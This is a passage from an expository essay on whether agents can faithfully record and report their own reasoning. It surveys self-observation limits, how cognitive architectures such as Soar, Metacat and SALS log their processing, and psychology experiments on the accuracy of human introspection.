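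A second machine could record every step the robot takes without adding any steps to the robot's run. That would give the robot a complete record of its own processing, but not of the recorder's. If the recorder counts as part of the agent, the regress starts again.

A better solution is available if the robot is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same steps. The robot can then store its program, its starting state and each input as it arrives. Storing an input is a step but not a new input, so it needs no entry of its own. From this record, the robot could reconstruct every past step, including the steps that wrote the record. The regress therefore rules out a log with one entry per step, but not this compact record. However, reconstructing the steps takes further steps, so the robot can never finish reviewing a run that includes the review.

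### The contrary robot

Some predictions fail because the agent reads them. Suppose the corridor robot consults its self-model before each trip and then takes whichever of the two corridors the model didn't predict. Every prediction will be wrong, and a better self-model wouldn't help, because the robot does the opposite no matter how the prediction was made.

Let *f*(*x*) be the corridor the robot takes after reading the prediction *x*. The prediction is right only if *f*(*x*) = *x*, in which case mathematicians call *x* a fixed point of *f*. The contrary robot has no fixed point, but many other agents do:

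- A robot that ignores its predictions and always takes corridor A has one fixed point, so the prediction "A" is right.
- An obedient robot takes whichever corridor it reads. Both predictions are right, but for that reason neither reveals anything about how the robot would have chosen without them.
- A robot that reads a predicted speed of *x* metres per second and drives at 2 − *x* is still contrary, since a higher prediction makes it slower. But if the self-model predicts 1 metre per second, the robot drives at exactly that speed.

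Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own text, so the contrary robot could be programmed to run its own text, see which corridor the run ends in, and take the other. A robot programmed this way never chooses a corridor, because the text it runs begins by running the same text again, and so on forever. The theorem provides fixed points for programs, which may run forever, but not for a choice between two corridors. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) has a similar example. No number is equal to itself plus one, but if one numbers all the programs, some program *e* computes the same function as program *e* + 1.

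An outsider, such as a porter, can predict the robot correctly every time if he sees the self-model's prediction and knows that the robot will do the opposite, as long as he doesn't tell the robot what he expects.

### An observer inside the system

The philosopher Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic, so being deterministic does not exempt a digital agent.

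The theorem assumes that the observer is only part of the system and that whatever it learns must show up in its own state. The central condition in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) is that if the observer's own state is the same in two different states of the whole system, the observer cannot tell those two states apart. At least one such pair exists in any nontrivial case. For classical systems, *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) gives what it calls an obvious reason, which is that the observer is only part of what it has to describe.

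For the corridor robot, the self-model is the observer and the whole robot is the system. If the actual wet-floor penalty is either 2 or 4, and the self-model holds a copy of it, the penalty and the copy have four possible combinations, but the self-model has only two states. When the copy reads 4, the actual penalty could be 4, or it could be 2 with a faulty copy. A second copy to check the first would also be part of the robot, and it could also be wrong.

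But if the copying never fails, the mismatched combinations never occur, and the robot can use its self-model to tell a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 4. Breuer's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the robot from correctly modeling the penalty or any other particular variable. It does mean the robot can't rule out every possible error in its self-model by consulting the self-model alone. The theorem also concerns only present states, so it doesn't prevent an agent from finding out later what state it was in.

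Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, concludes that no observer can perfectly observe his own state, where "perfectly" means getting the right answer whatever that state is. Like the contrary robot argument, his proof relies on the observer being able to swap the answers "yes" and "no". Aerts notes that an observer who always answers "yes" might be right in half of all cases without observing anything.

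### Incomplete but faithful

Every self-model leaves something out, but it can still be faithful if the differences it ignores have no effect on anything it describes. For example, "I add 4 points for a wet floor and take the lower total" leaves out every write to the log, but those writes don't affect which corridor the robot takes. These results therefore don't rule out a faithful self-model, because an omitted detail that might have affected the behaviour may not have done so.

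The robot's original self-model was unfaithful because its trace left out whether the shorter corridor was wet. Breuer's theorem guarantees that some states will be indistinguishable in the self-model, but a wet corridor and a dry one needn't be among them. One extra bit in each trace entry would record whether the corridor was wet.

The other two limits also leave room for a faithful self-model. If the robot logs each trip instead of each step, the regress never begins, because writing an entry isn't a trip. The contrary robot can have a faithful self-model even though every prediction it reads about its next trip is wrong. Its model can be "I read the prediction and take the other corridor," which is a correct account of what causes its choice. An experimenter could confirm this by changing the prediction.

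Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a generalised version of a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor to suggest that no system with more than one property can express all of its own properties. Suppose a robot has 10 possible states. A property could hold in any combination of those states, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible properties. If each state can express only one property, the robot can express at most 10 of them. Ten might be enough for most purposes if they are the right ones, so someone still has to decide what the self-model should cover.

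The agent may not be able to tell from its trace alone whether they are. The corridor robot would have had to compare its first two weeks of entries with something outside them to learn that wet floors mattered, such as the result of a trip on which an experimenter deliberately wet the floor.

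## What do agents that log their own reasoning record, and what do they leave out?

One extra bit in each entry would have repaired the corridor robot's trace, but its designers would have had to know which bit to add. People who build agents that log their own reasoning must decide what to record about every kind of event in the program, and their decisions vary widely. To compare the results, Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases and found 5,689 records. After about eight months of sorting, they had 101 relevant reports, none later than 2023. They then asked 20 questions about each architecture, including what its trace covers, how detailed it is, and whether anyone has evaluated it.

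The review gives three different totals for the architectures it covers: 36 in the abstract, 37 in the results (28 named and 9 unnamed) and 35 in the discussion. This makes the percentages slightly uncertain. A more important limitation is that only one person screened each record and one person read 77 of the 101 reports, which the reviewers admit may have made some of their judgements subjective.

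Agents that log their own reasoning record very different things. CARINA, an architecture behind a tutoring program, logs the inputs, outputs, goals and priority of each of its functions. GPME, which attaches to another agent and monitors it, merges everything that agent makes available at one moment into a single frame, so it can link a raw image to the faces the agent recognised in it. The BICA family stores whole mental states, each from a particular viewpoint. One state might hold what the agent thinks a man currently believes about what a woman is aware of. About 56 per cent of the architectures record only symbols, and another 22 per cent attach numbers to them, such as a degree of confidence. D20 is the only one that records just the numerical states of a learning system.

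The reviewers found no usable information for about a third of their entries. For at least half of the architectures, they found nothing about how detailed the trace is or how well it works. Some of the designs may never have run. More than 85 per cent of the named architectures have a reported implementation of the trace, but only 30 per cent of the unnamed ones do.

### Has anyone checked a log against the run?

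None of the 20 questions covers whether a trace matches the processing it records, and none of the evaluations that Nolte and colleagues describe measured this. Researchers mostly measured whether the agent did better with its trace than without it, but only six architectures, about 17 per cent, had a numerical comparison of the same agent with the trace-using part switched on and off.

In one of these tests, the experimenters made more and more of the CARINA tutor's learning resources unavailable. Up to 98 per cent of the resources it retrieved were valid with its record of memory events switched on, against 71 per cent with the record switched off. In another, an agent built on ACT-R, a long-established model of human thinking, generally did worse when it used its record of past actions, except on randomised or smaller versions of the problem. A trace can be useful even if it leaves out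 most of what caused a decision, as long as it covers the part where the mistakes happen. A complete and correct trace could also make an agent worse, for instance by taking too long to search.

For some systems even this comparison makes no sense. SCADS, which simulates how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways of adding, finds new methods by analysing traces of its earlier attempts. Without the traces it would stop learning, so the test would compare a program that can learn with one that can't.

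The absence of this measurement is odd, because it should be fairly easy to make in a program built from explicit rules. An engineer could run the program under an ordinary debugger and compare the debugger's record with the agent's own trace, or change one input and see whether the right entry in the trace changes. Nobody in the review seems to have done this, so the best evidence about what these traces leave out comes from their designs.

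### Soar records automatically and still misses reasons

Soar is a general-purpose architecture from the early 1980s. It stores its knowledge of what to do as if-then rules, and its working memory holds its current situation, including sensory input, inferences and goals. Nuxoll and Laird (2012), in *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory*, gave Soar a record of its past. Each time the agent acts in the world, the software stores a snapshot of working memory as an episode.

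The agent doesn't choose what to remember, because choosing would interfere with its reasoning and it probably couldn't tell in advance which experiences would matter later. To save space, the software stores only what changed since the previous episode. This loses no information, since the agent can rebuild any snapshot from the changes.

Nuxoll and Laird tested the memory in a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the agent moves around a grid eating food worth 5 or 10 points. To decide whether to go north, the agent looks for the episode that best matches going north from a place like this one. It then retrieves the episode that came next and subtracts the earlier score from the later one. If the score went up by 10, north is worth 10. The agent does the same for the other directions and picks the best. It began with no memories, so its early predictions mostly failed, but they soon became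 nearly perfect.

Suppose the agent goes north because it remembers finding 10 points in a similar place. The new episode will contain its surroundings, including the food it could see, and the command to move north, but not the memory that led to the decision. If the agent later looks up why it went north, it won't find that reason in the episode. Nuxoll and Laird deliberately excluded memory searches and their results, because otherwise an episode could contain an earlier episode, which could contain another, and so on.

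Soar leaves out other steps of its deliberation too. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it opens a temporary workspace called a substate, works on the problem there, and deletes the substate once it has an answer. Nolte and colleagues report that, in a later description of Soar, episodes exclude substates on the grounds that the agent can reconstruct them from the rest. As a result, the record is least complete for decisions that needed a substate, which are the ones that took the most thought.

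The version that Nuxoll and Laird tested also drops items that seem unimportant. Each item in working memory has an activation level, which rises when a rule uses the item and then decays exponentially. Items below a threshold don't go into the episode. Activation is a sensible guess at relevance, but an item that a rule used once, early on, to set the agent's whole course might fall below the threshold before the next snapshot.

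Nuxoll and Laird also tried recording every processing cycle instead of every action. The agents performed about the same, even though recording every cycle could capture intermediate steps that recording every action missed. Comparing only the agents' scores would not reveal this difference between the records.

### Three ways to decide what matters

Metacat solves letter puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to?" Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet fails here because nothing comes after *z*. Metacat's predecessor, Copycat, could hit the same dead end repeatedly because it kept no record of it. Metacat logs such dead ends as "snags", and it is the only architecture Nolte and colleagues know of that records failures as events in their own right. When the same bad idea recurs in its trace, Metacat temporarily makes the themes behind that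 idea less likely to come up. If it has to do this too often without making progress, it gives up.

Metacat records only the few dozen events, out of hundreds in a run, that pass a threshold of importance. This record is enough for the program to get out of a loop, but it is less satisfactory as an explanation of the program's answer, because many small events below the threshold may together have contributed to that answer. Nolte and colleagues found little information about how Metacat weighs importance, so it is hard to say which influences the record omits.

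Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman built a system that detects tampering by logging every rule that fires and every check of whether a rule applies. During a training period, it learns which events occur in every cycle. If one of these events is later missing from a cycle, the system treats the corresponding rule as possibly damaged and restores it from a backup.

A missing entry is informative here because the log covers every event of that kind, whereas in Metacat it might mean that nothing happened or that something minor did. Kennedy's ban on letting the object level influence its own trace helps keep missing entries informative, since a damaged program that could write to the log might supply the entries that should be missing. The monitor also needs monitoring, so Kennedy and Sloman used two meta-levels that monitor each other. They pointed out that a meta-level that has gone wrong cannot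 observe the other one repairing it; observing that repair would take a third meta-level.

Their system also comes closest to testing fidelity. A separate program can deliberately introduce faults so that one meta-level can learn what the other's repairs look like. These faults change the processing itself, so if a damaged rule's usual log entry disappeared, that would show that the log depends on whether the rule is working. However, the faults were meant to train the meta-level, and the review gives no figure for how often the log was right.

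Meta-AQUA reads short stories and tries to explain what happens in them and learn from its misunderstandings. Its trace is a graph of mental states and processes, with labelled links showing how one led to another. In a story about a driver, for example, the state "run out of gas" might enable an inference, which results in the conclusion that the driver should have filled up when the tank was low. The trace also records when Meta-AQUA fails to retrieve a memory, using a node for the missing information that is marked as outside its current beliefs.

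To diagnose a mistake, Meta-AQUA compares this graph with patterns its designers wrote in advance. These include patterns for contradictions, false expectations and memory failures, as well as for successes. Each pattern points to the parts of the trace where the cause probably lies and suggests what to learn. For example, if the program meets a new kind of story, the matching pattern might point to an explanation that was too narrow and should be generalised.

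Michael Cox, one of the designers, argued that a trace needs only enough detail to capture the causes and content of reasoning failures. This is reasonable for a program that uses its trace to learn from failures, but it means that the designers' ideas about how reasoning goes wrong determine what the program can find out about itself. If the program fails in a way that fits none of the patterns, this method can't diagnose the failure, even if the trace contains all the relevant steps.

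### SALS and the cube on the pyramid

A layer that reads a trace can learn the wrong lesson from it even when the trace contains the right events. *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (Morgan, 2013) describes SALS, a system with five layers of control that Morgan built for his doctorate at MIT. At the bottom is a simulated gripper that moves cubes and pyramids around a table. The deliberative layer makes plans for the gripper, and the reflective layer above it makes plans for the deliberative layer, deciding, for example, whether it should search its stock of plans from the newest or from the oldest. The user supplies plans in English, such as "stack a cube on a pyramid".

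Each planning layer learns about the one below from two streams of events. One records when an action in the lower layer starts and finishes. The other contains change events, which record what was added to or removed from an object's description and when. When the gripper lifts a cube, for instance, a change event records the removal of the fact that the cube is on the table. It doesn't include a reason for the change. To find one, the upper layer compares the states before and after an action and learns a rule that predicts the difference.

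The upper layer learns from its own copy of the lower layer's knowledge, which it rebuilds from the change events. Because learning is slow, using a copy lets the lower layer keep running at full speed. But the copy is always somewhat out of date. The upper layer also processes the two streams at different rates, so its records are "accurate for different points of time in the past". Morgan reports that this works in practice because activity comes in bursts, and the learning can catch up in the pauses.

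Morgan explains SALS with a story in which its goal is to have one block on top of another. It considers its newest plan, to stack a cube on a pyramid, predicts that the plan will work, and tries it. The cube falls off the pyramid onto the table. The deliberative layer learns that dropping a block over a pyramid leaves two blocks on the table. The reflective layer, whose goal is to avoid plans that fail, learns that picking a recently learned plan leads to failure when the goals are like the present ones. Next time, SALS searches from the oldest plan, finds "stack a pyramid on a cube", and succeeds.

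The deliberative layer's rule is reasonably close to the cause, since the shape of the lower block explains the fall. The reflective layer's rule is about its own planning, and it is accurate but not faithful. Searching from the newest plan failed only because the user happened to supply the bad plan last. If the user had supplied the two plans in the opposite order, SALS would have succeeded at once and learned no rule against recent plans. The rule would also become useless if the list were shuffled now.

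Morgan notes that the oldest plan happened to be the right one, and suggests that a more elaborate system could organise its plans by goal or location. But SALS lists its plans by time, so the rule refers to time. The reflective layer also predicts failures from the structure of plans and goals, without imagining what will happen to the blocks, so it doesn't use what the deliberative layer has just learned about pyramids.

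SALS can also pick out only two kinds of partial state, Morgan's term for a small piece of a layer's knowledge. A "property" describes one object, as in "the gripper that is me has stopped". A "relationship" connects two objects, as in "a cube is to the left of the gripper". Morgan gives an arch as an example of something too complex for SALS to pick out.

An arch is difficult for SALS because it involves three objects, and each statement connects only two. Suppose a green block lies across a red one and a blue one. SALS can record that a green block is on a red block and that a green block is on a blue block, but both statements would also be true if there were two green blocks, one on the red block and one on the blue. If some consequence depends on a single block resting on both supports, the layer cannot express that condition, even though it received every change that created the arch.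 Other details of the scene might happen to distinguish the two cases, but then the layer's rule would refer to those details instead of the cause.

When the reflective layer refers to one of the deliberative layer's goals, such as having a cube on a pyramid, SALS converts the whole goal into a single symbol. This keeps the reflective layer's knowledge simple, but a rule attached to that symbol doesn't automatically extend to the goal of having a pyramid on a pyramid, even though the lower pyramid's sloping sides would prevent both.

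### Seven kinds of loss

These designs lose information in different ways, and so do several others in the review. The corridor robot could suffer from all of them:

| Kind of loss | What it would do to the corridor robot's trace |
|---|---|
| Unlogged cause | The wet-floor signal affects the choice but never reaches the logger. |
| Selection | The logger keeps only trips that took unusually long, and most detours around wet floors don't. |
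| Coarse vocabulary | A corridor can be "open" or "closed" in the log, so a wet one goes down as "open". |
| Human-like label | The entry for adding 4 points reads "felt cautious". |
| Forgetting | The robot deletes entries after a week, including the only one from a wet day. |
| Delay | The entry pairs the choice with a floor reading from ten minutes later, when the floor has dried. |
| Disturbance | Writing the entry takes so long that the floor dries before the robot chooses. |

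Andrew Gordon and others, whose case Nolte and colleagues summarise, favour describing an agent's processing in terms from everyday psychology, such as memory and attention. They argue that people will think of the agent in these terms anyway, so using them should make its behaviour easier to predict and control. Everyday psychology also provides a ready-made set of concepts that apply to many kinds of reasoning and that different systems could share. A later architecture called MIDCA adopted Meta-AQUA's human-like vocabulary, which is a little evidence that systems can share these concepts.

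Labels that avoid human terms can be unreadable. An outsider can learn almost nothing from CARINA's "copySMUtoBCPUinput", for example. But a reader who sees a word such as "remember" may assume the program's memory works like a person's, when the word may stand for a single database lookup. CRAM, an architecture for household robots that several of the reviewers helped to develop, uses human terms but links each event to the software component that carried it out, so anyone who doubts a label can look up what it refers to. In the report that the review covers, CRAM's traces existed only as a specification, so this remains a proposal.

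Forgetting can bias an agent's record as well as leave gaps in it. An architecture that Nolte and colleagues call H13 keeps its record from growing unmanageably large in two ways. It replaces particular things with general categories, so a chair becomes a physical object and 3.0 becomes a number. It also gives each remembered process a durability score, which decays over time and rises when the process helps to achieve a goal. A process whose score falls below a threshold can disappear from the record. A robot with this kind of memory would gradually lose the reasoning that didn't help it, so if it tried to describe how it usually thinks, it would base the description mostly on its successes.

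Disturbance is the hardest loss to rule out. SALS reduces it by learning in parallel with acting, whereas MIDCA alternates between thinking about itself and thinking about the world, so one has to wait for the other. In the version of Soar that Nuxoll and Laird used, self-observation could also change the record itself. An item's activation rises whenever a rule that fires has tested it. If a designer added rules to monitor an item, those rules would keep its activation high, and the item would stay in the episodes even if the agent's ordinary reasoning had stopped using it.

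The agent can repair some of these losses later. If every entry has a timestamp, it can match a delayed record to the right action, and a link to the underlying code lets it correct a misleading label. It can't recover a cause that was never logged, or details that coarse vocabulary left out if the original data are gone. For example, the corridors recorded as "open" in the robot's log could have been wet or dry.

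### Working the reasoning out again

An agent could also keep a short record of the situation and work out its reasons when someone asks for them. Soar's designers rely on this when they leave out substates. This approach saves space and could also produce a better explanation for a human listener. Nolte and colleagues note that traces are often very hard even for experts to understand, and some developers have had to build special interfaces for reading them. A reconstruction can skip the routine steps and focus on what the listener wants to know.

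An agent can also find causes missing from its log by intervening on itself, rerunning a decision with changed inputs. Suppose the corridor robot restores the two corridor lengths from an old entry and reruns its decision while the floors are dry. It chooses corridor A, but the entry shows that it took corridor B, so the lengths weren't the whole cause. If it repeats the run, changing one sensor reading at a time, it will eventually try a wet floor in corridor A and choose corridor B, which identifies the wet floor as a cause.

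However, this works only if the robot still decides in the same way when it reruns the decision. Soar has a learning mechanism called chunking, which turns the result of deliberation into a new rule. When Nuxoll and Laird combined chunking with their episodic memory, the agent became faster because it could skip the memory search in situations it had already dealt with. But if the agent reran one of its early decisions after chunking, it would make the same choice by applying a single rule instead of searching for a similar episode and comparing scores.

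Another of their experiments shows how much a reconstruction can differ from the original. An agent in the food-eating game moved at random for a fixed period while its memory recorded what happened. It then stopped, reviewed its episodes, and worked out rules for which way to move given the contents of the neighbouring squares. This succeeded as a way of learning, and when the agent started moving again, it played almost perfectly except in situations unlike any it had recorded.

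But suppose someone then asked the agent why it had gone north on an early move that it had chosen at random. If it consulted its new rules, it might answer that there was bonus food to the north. That may well be true, and the rule would be a good reason to go that way, but the answer would be a post hoc account. The recorded episode wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would show the food to the north and the move towards it.

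## How accurate are people's accounts of their own thinking?

The game-playing agent in the last example would explain a random move by a rule it learned later. People can make much the same mistake. In one experiment, researchers asked 52 shoppers to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and say which was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

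In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued from this and similar experiments that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their view, someone who explains a choice works out what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, rather than remembering how she made it. She would cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table because only the knit seems a good reason for preferring it. Her guess will sometimes be right, but a stranger could arrive at it in the same way.

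### Reasons that a stranger could have given

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The experimenters hoped that this pair would make more of them say "Tide". Across eight such prompts, the expected answers rose on average from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

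Some of those answers may have been correct. If 10 per cent of students say "Tide" without the prompt and 20 per cent say it with the prompt, about half of the prompted students who said it would have done so anyway. A student who mentioned her mother could have been one of them. The experiment shows that the group as a whole left out a cause, but not which students were wrong.

People also named causes that had no effect. A group of 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the readers found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

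Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned this hint. But Maier had first shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord hadn't. So even the people who correctly named the real hint may have been guessing.

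If people explain themselves by guessing at plausible causes, an outsider should be able to guess equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the woman on four qualities, then judged how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file judged how such factors would influence their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

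| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people in a culture know what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were almost useless, and they resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Li later proposed a similar test of privileged access for language models.

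These results are weaker than they look. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so chance could easily have changed it a lot. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows how the coffee affected any particular reader's judgment. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the comparison with observers confounded, because a reader who notices what sways her might agree with an observer who remembers being swayed in the same way.

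Nisbett and Wilson conceded that a shopper might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the factor they varied might not have been the most important one. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and several they expected to be irrelevant had one. Their predictions were no better than their subjects' reports, which is fairly good evidence that both relied on the same kind of guess.

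Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) also questions what the stocking experiment shows, because the shoppers may have gone from left to right, switching to each new pair as long as it was no worse than the last. If so, they chose by a rule about quality and were right to deny that position as such had attracted them. But a shopper following this rule would have passed over the chosen pair if an experimenter had moved it to the far left. Position therefore made a difference at one level of detail, and the rule explains why at a finer level. A shopper would have given a faithful account by reporting the rule, but not by praising the knit.

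### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

A typical experiment of this kind compares groups, so nobody can check an individual's reasons. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but that no experimental programme had continued its work. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy.

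In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the other photograph, and so asked them to explain a choice they hadn't made.

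Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent, and no more than 26 per cent when those they mentioned later are included. Both rates are a little too high, because people who have caught one swap look out for the next. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) leaves out the trials that followed a first detection and gives rates of 8.2 per cent at the time and 20.4 per cent overall. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed swaps but were afraid to say so.

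A few people gave a reason that could not have been true, praising a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as liking her smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. So people sometimes kept their original reason even when they didn't notice the swap.

Johansson and colleagues also had three people rate the explanations without knowing which choices had been swapped. Explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. On what the researchers call a radical reading, people may invent their reasons for real choices too, and anyone who thinks a given reason is true has to argue for it.

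That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Two explanations can sound alike even if one comes from memory and the other from looking at the picture. Someone holding a photograph may also take "why did you choose her?" to be asking what is attractive about the face in it, and answer truthfully. The experiment shows that a person can give confident reasons without access to the real ones, but not how often this happens when nobody has swapped the pictures. Vogel writes in a Lund University thesis that researchers know very little about the mechanisms of choice blindness.

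People may also keep their preferences while losing track of what they chose. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to decisions about investments and pensions. When people did not notice that their choice had been swapped, 20 per cent of their answers implied a significant change of preference, but 62 per cent were consistent with their original preference.

In choice blindness, the experimenter knows that a given reason is wrong but not what the right one would be. Michael Gazzaniga knew more about why his patients chose as they did. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, each half saw only what appeared on the opposite side, and usually only the left half could speak. In a test that Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw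 while the right half saw a snowy scene. He then chose a matching picture with each hand. His right hand, which the left half controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel, which goes with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

The talking left half of the brain had not seen the snow, so its explanation was like that of the corridor robot, whose log recorded the choice of corridor but not the wet floor. Gazzaniga came to think that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. This is the clearest case in which someone gives a false reason and the true one is known, but it comes from a handful of people with unusual brains. In an intact brain, the two halves exchange a great deal of information, so the speaker may often have the information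 that the patient's left half lacked.

### Conditions in which people do better

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment but changed how they asked people about some of their choices. As before, each person made 15 choices with no time limit, and the experimenters swapped the photographs three times. For two of the swaps, they showed the person the photograph and asked for reasons as in the original experiment, and people missed the swap about as often as they had then. For the other swap, they handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the person about how they had made the choice. In these cases people detected the swap 80 per cent of the time.

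The interviewer tries to bring the person back to one moment by asking what they saw, heard or felt when the choice began. If the person starts to justify the choice or talk about what they usually like, the interviewer steers them back. The interviewer also watches for signs that the person is reliving the moment, such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but think people can learn to become aware of it.

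The 80 per cent figure measures whether people remember which face they chose, not whether they know why they chose it. The interview also takes longer than the ordinary question, keeps the wrong face out of sight and makes people go back over the right one, and any of these differences could have helped. The result does refute the idea that the original choice has vanished from memory by the time someone explains the wrong face.

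*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measures people's knowledge of the causes of their choices more directly. Each person makes 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The experimenters vary nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The person then reports how much weight they gave each attribute, and the researchers calculate the weights that best fit the person's actual choices. For the corridor robot, the weights would be the points it gives to length and to a wet floor.

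The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the study with films, where people had to watch a trailer for one of the films they had chosen. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

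People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 40 per cent of participants added up all the weighted attributes. The others used shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute that mattered most to them. People who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't, so their reports were better than chance but far from reliable.

Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Bellows's comparison in a fairer form, showing each observer all of one participant's choices and paying observers for accuracy. The participants still described their own choices more accurately than the observers did. They were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

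This and the sample of 1,144 people across five studies make Morris and colleagues' evidence for privileged access much stronger than Nisbett and Bellows's evidence against it. But Morris and colleagues' task made self-knowledge easy. The experimenters listed every relevant attribute, so participants didn't have to discover an unlikely influence such as the position of a stocking. Someone who already knew that she hated traffic could also have reported a large weight for it without observing any of her 100 decisions. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people for their weights before they make the choices. If those answers were equally accurate, people would know what they value but might not be observing how they decide.

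Another way to improve reports is to collect them while the person is thinking. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can say aloud the thoughts already in their attention without disturbing them much. Nichols and Stich describe some of the evidence in *Reading One's Own Mind*, including a task in which people think aloud as they multiply 36 by 24. The researcher checks their words against the steps the problem requires. Suppose someone says "36 times 4 is 134", then "36 times 20 is 720", and answers 854. The correct answer is 864. The slip in the first step accounts exactly for the missing 10, so she is very unlikely to have reached her answer by an unrelated route.

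People can also recall their thinking accurately if they do so soon enough. In a study by Hamilton and Sanford, which Nichols and Stich take from Ericsson and Simon, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and judged whether they were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through strings of letters in their heads. The more letters someone reported, the longer the judgment had taken, as we would expect if they had really run through those letters.

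Talking might change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Just thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). But people who were asked to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who stayed silent. To explain a step, you have to find a reason for it, and looking for one can improve the work. The explanation may then be faithful to how a person solved the problem while explaining it, but not to how they would have solved it otherwise.

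Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down. Equal scores also don't prove that people thought in the same way, just as Soar's scores didn't show how much its record left out. Thinking aloud can capture only what reaches a person's attention, so the shopper with the stockings could have talked throughout without mentioning that she was moving to the right.

### Four theories of self-knowledge

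Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people know their own minds, and their theories make different predictions about where people will be mistaken.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that people understand their own minds using the same theory they use to understand other people's, and that the feeling of observing one's thoughts directly is an illusion. If she is right, mistakes about oneself should resemble mistakes about others, and a young child shouldn't be able to recognise a mental state in herself before she can recognise it in someone else.

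Gopnik's best-known evidence involves a sweet box that turns out to contain pencils. Three-year-olds who have seen the pencils tend to say that another person will expect pencils too. In 1988 she and Janet Astington found that many children make the same mistake about themselves, saying they had thought the box held pencils before they opened it.

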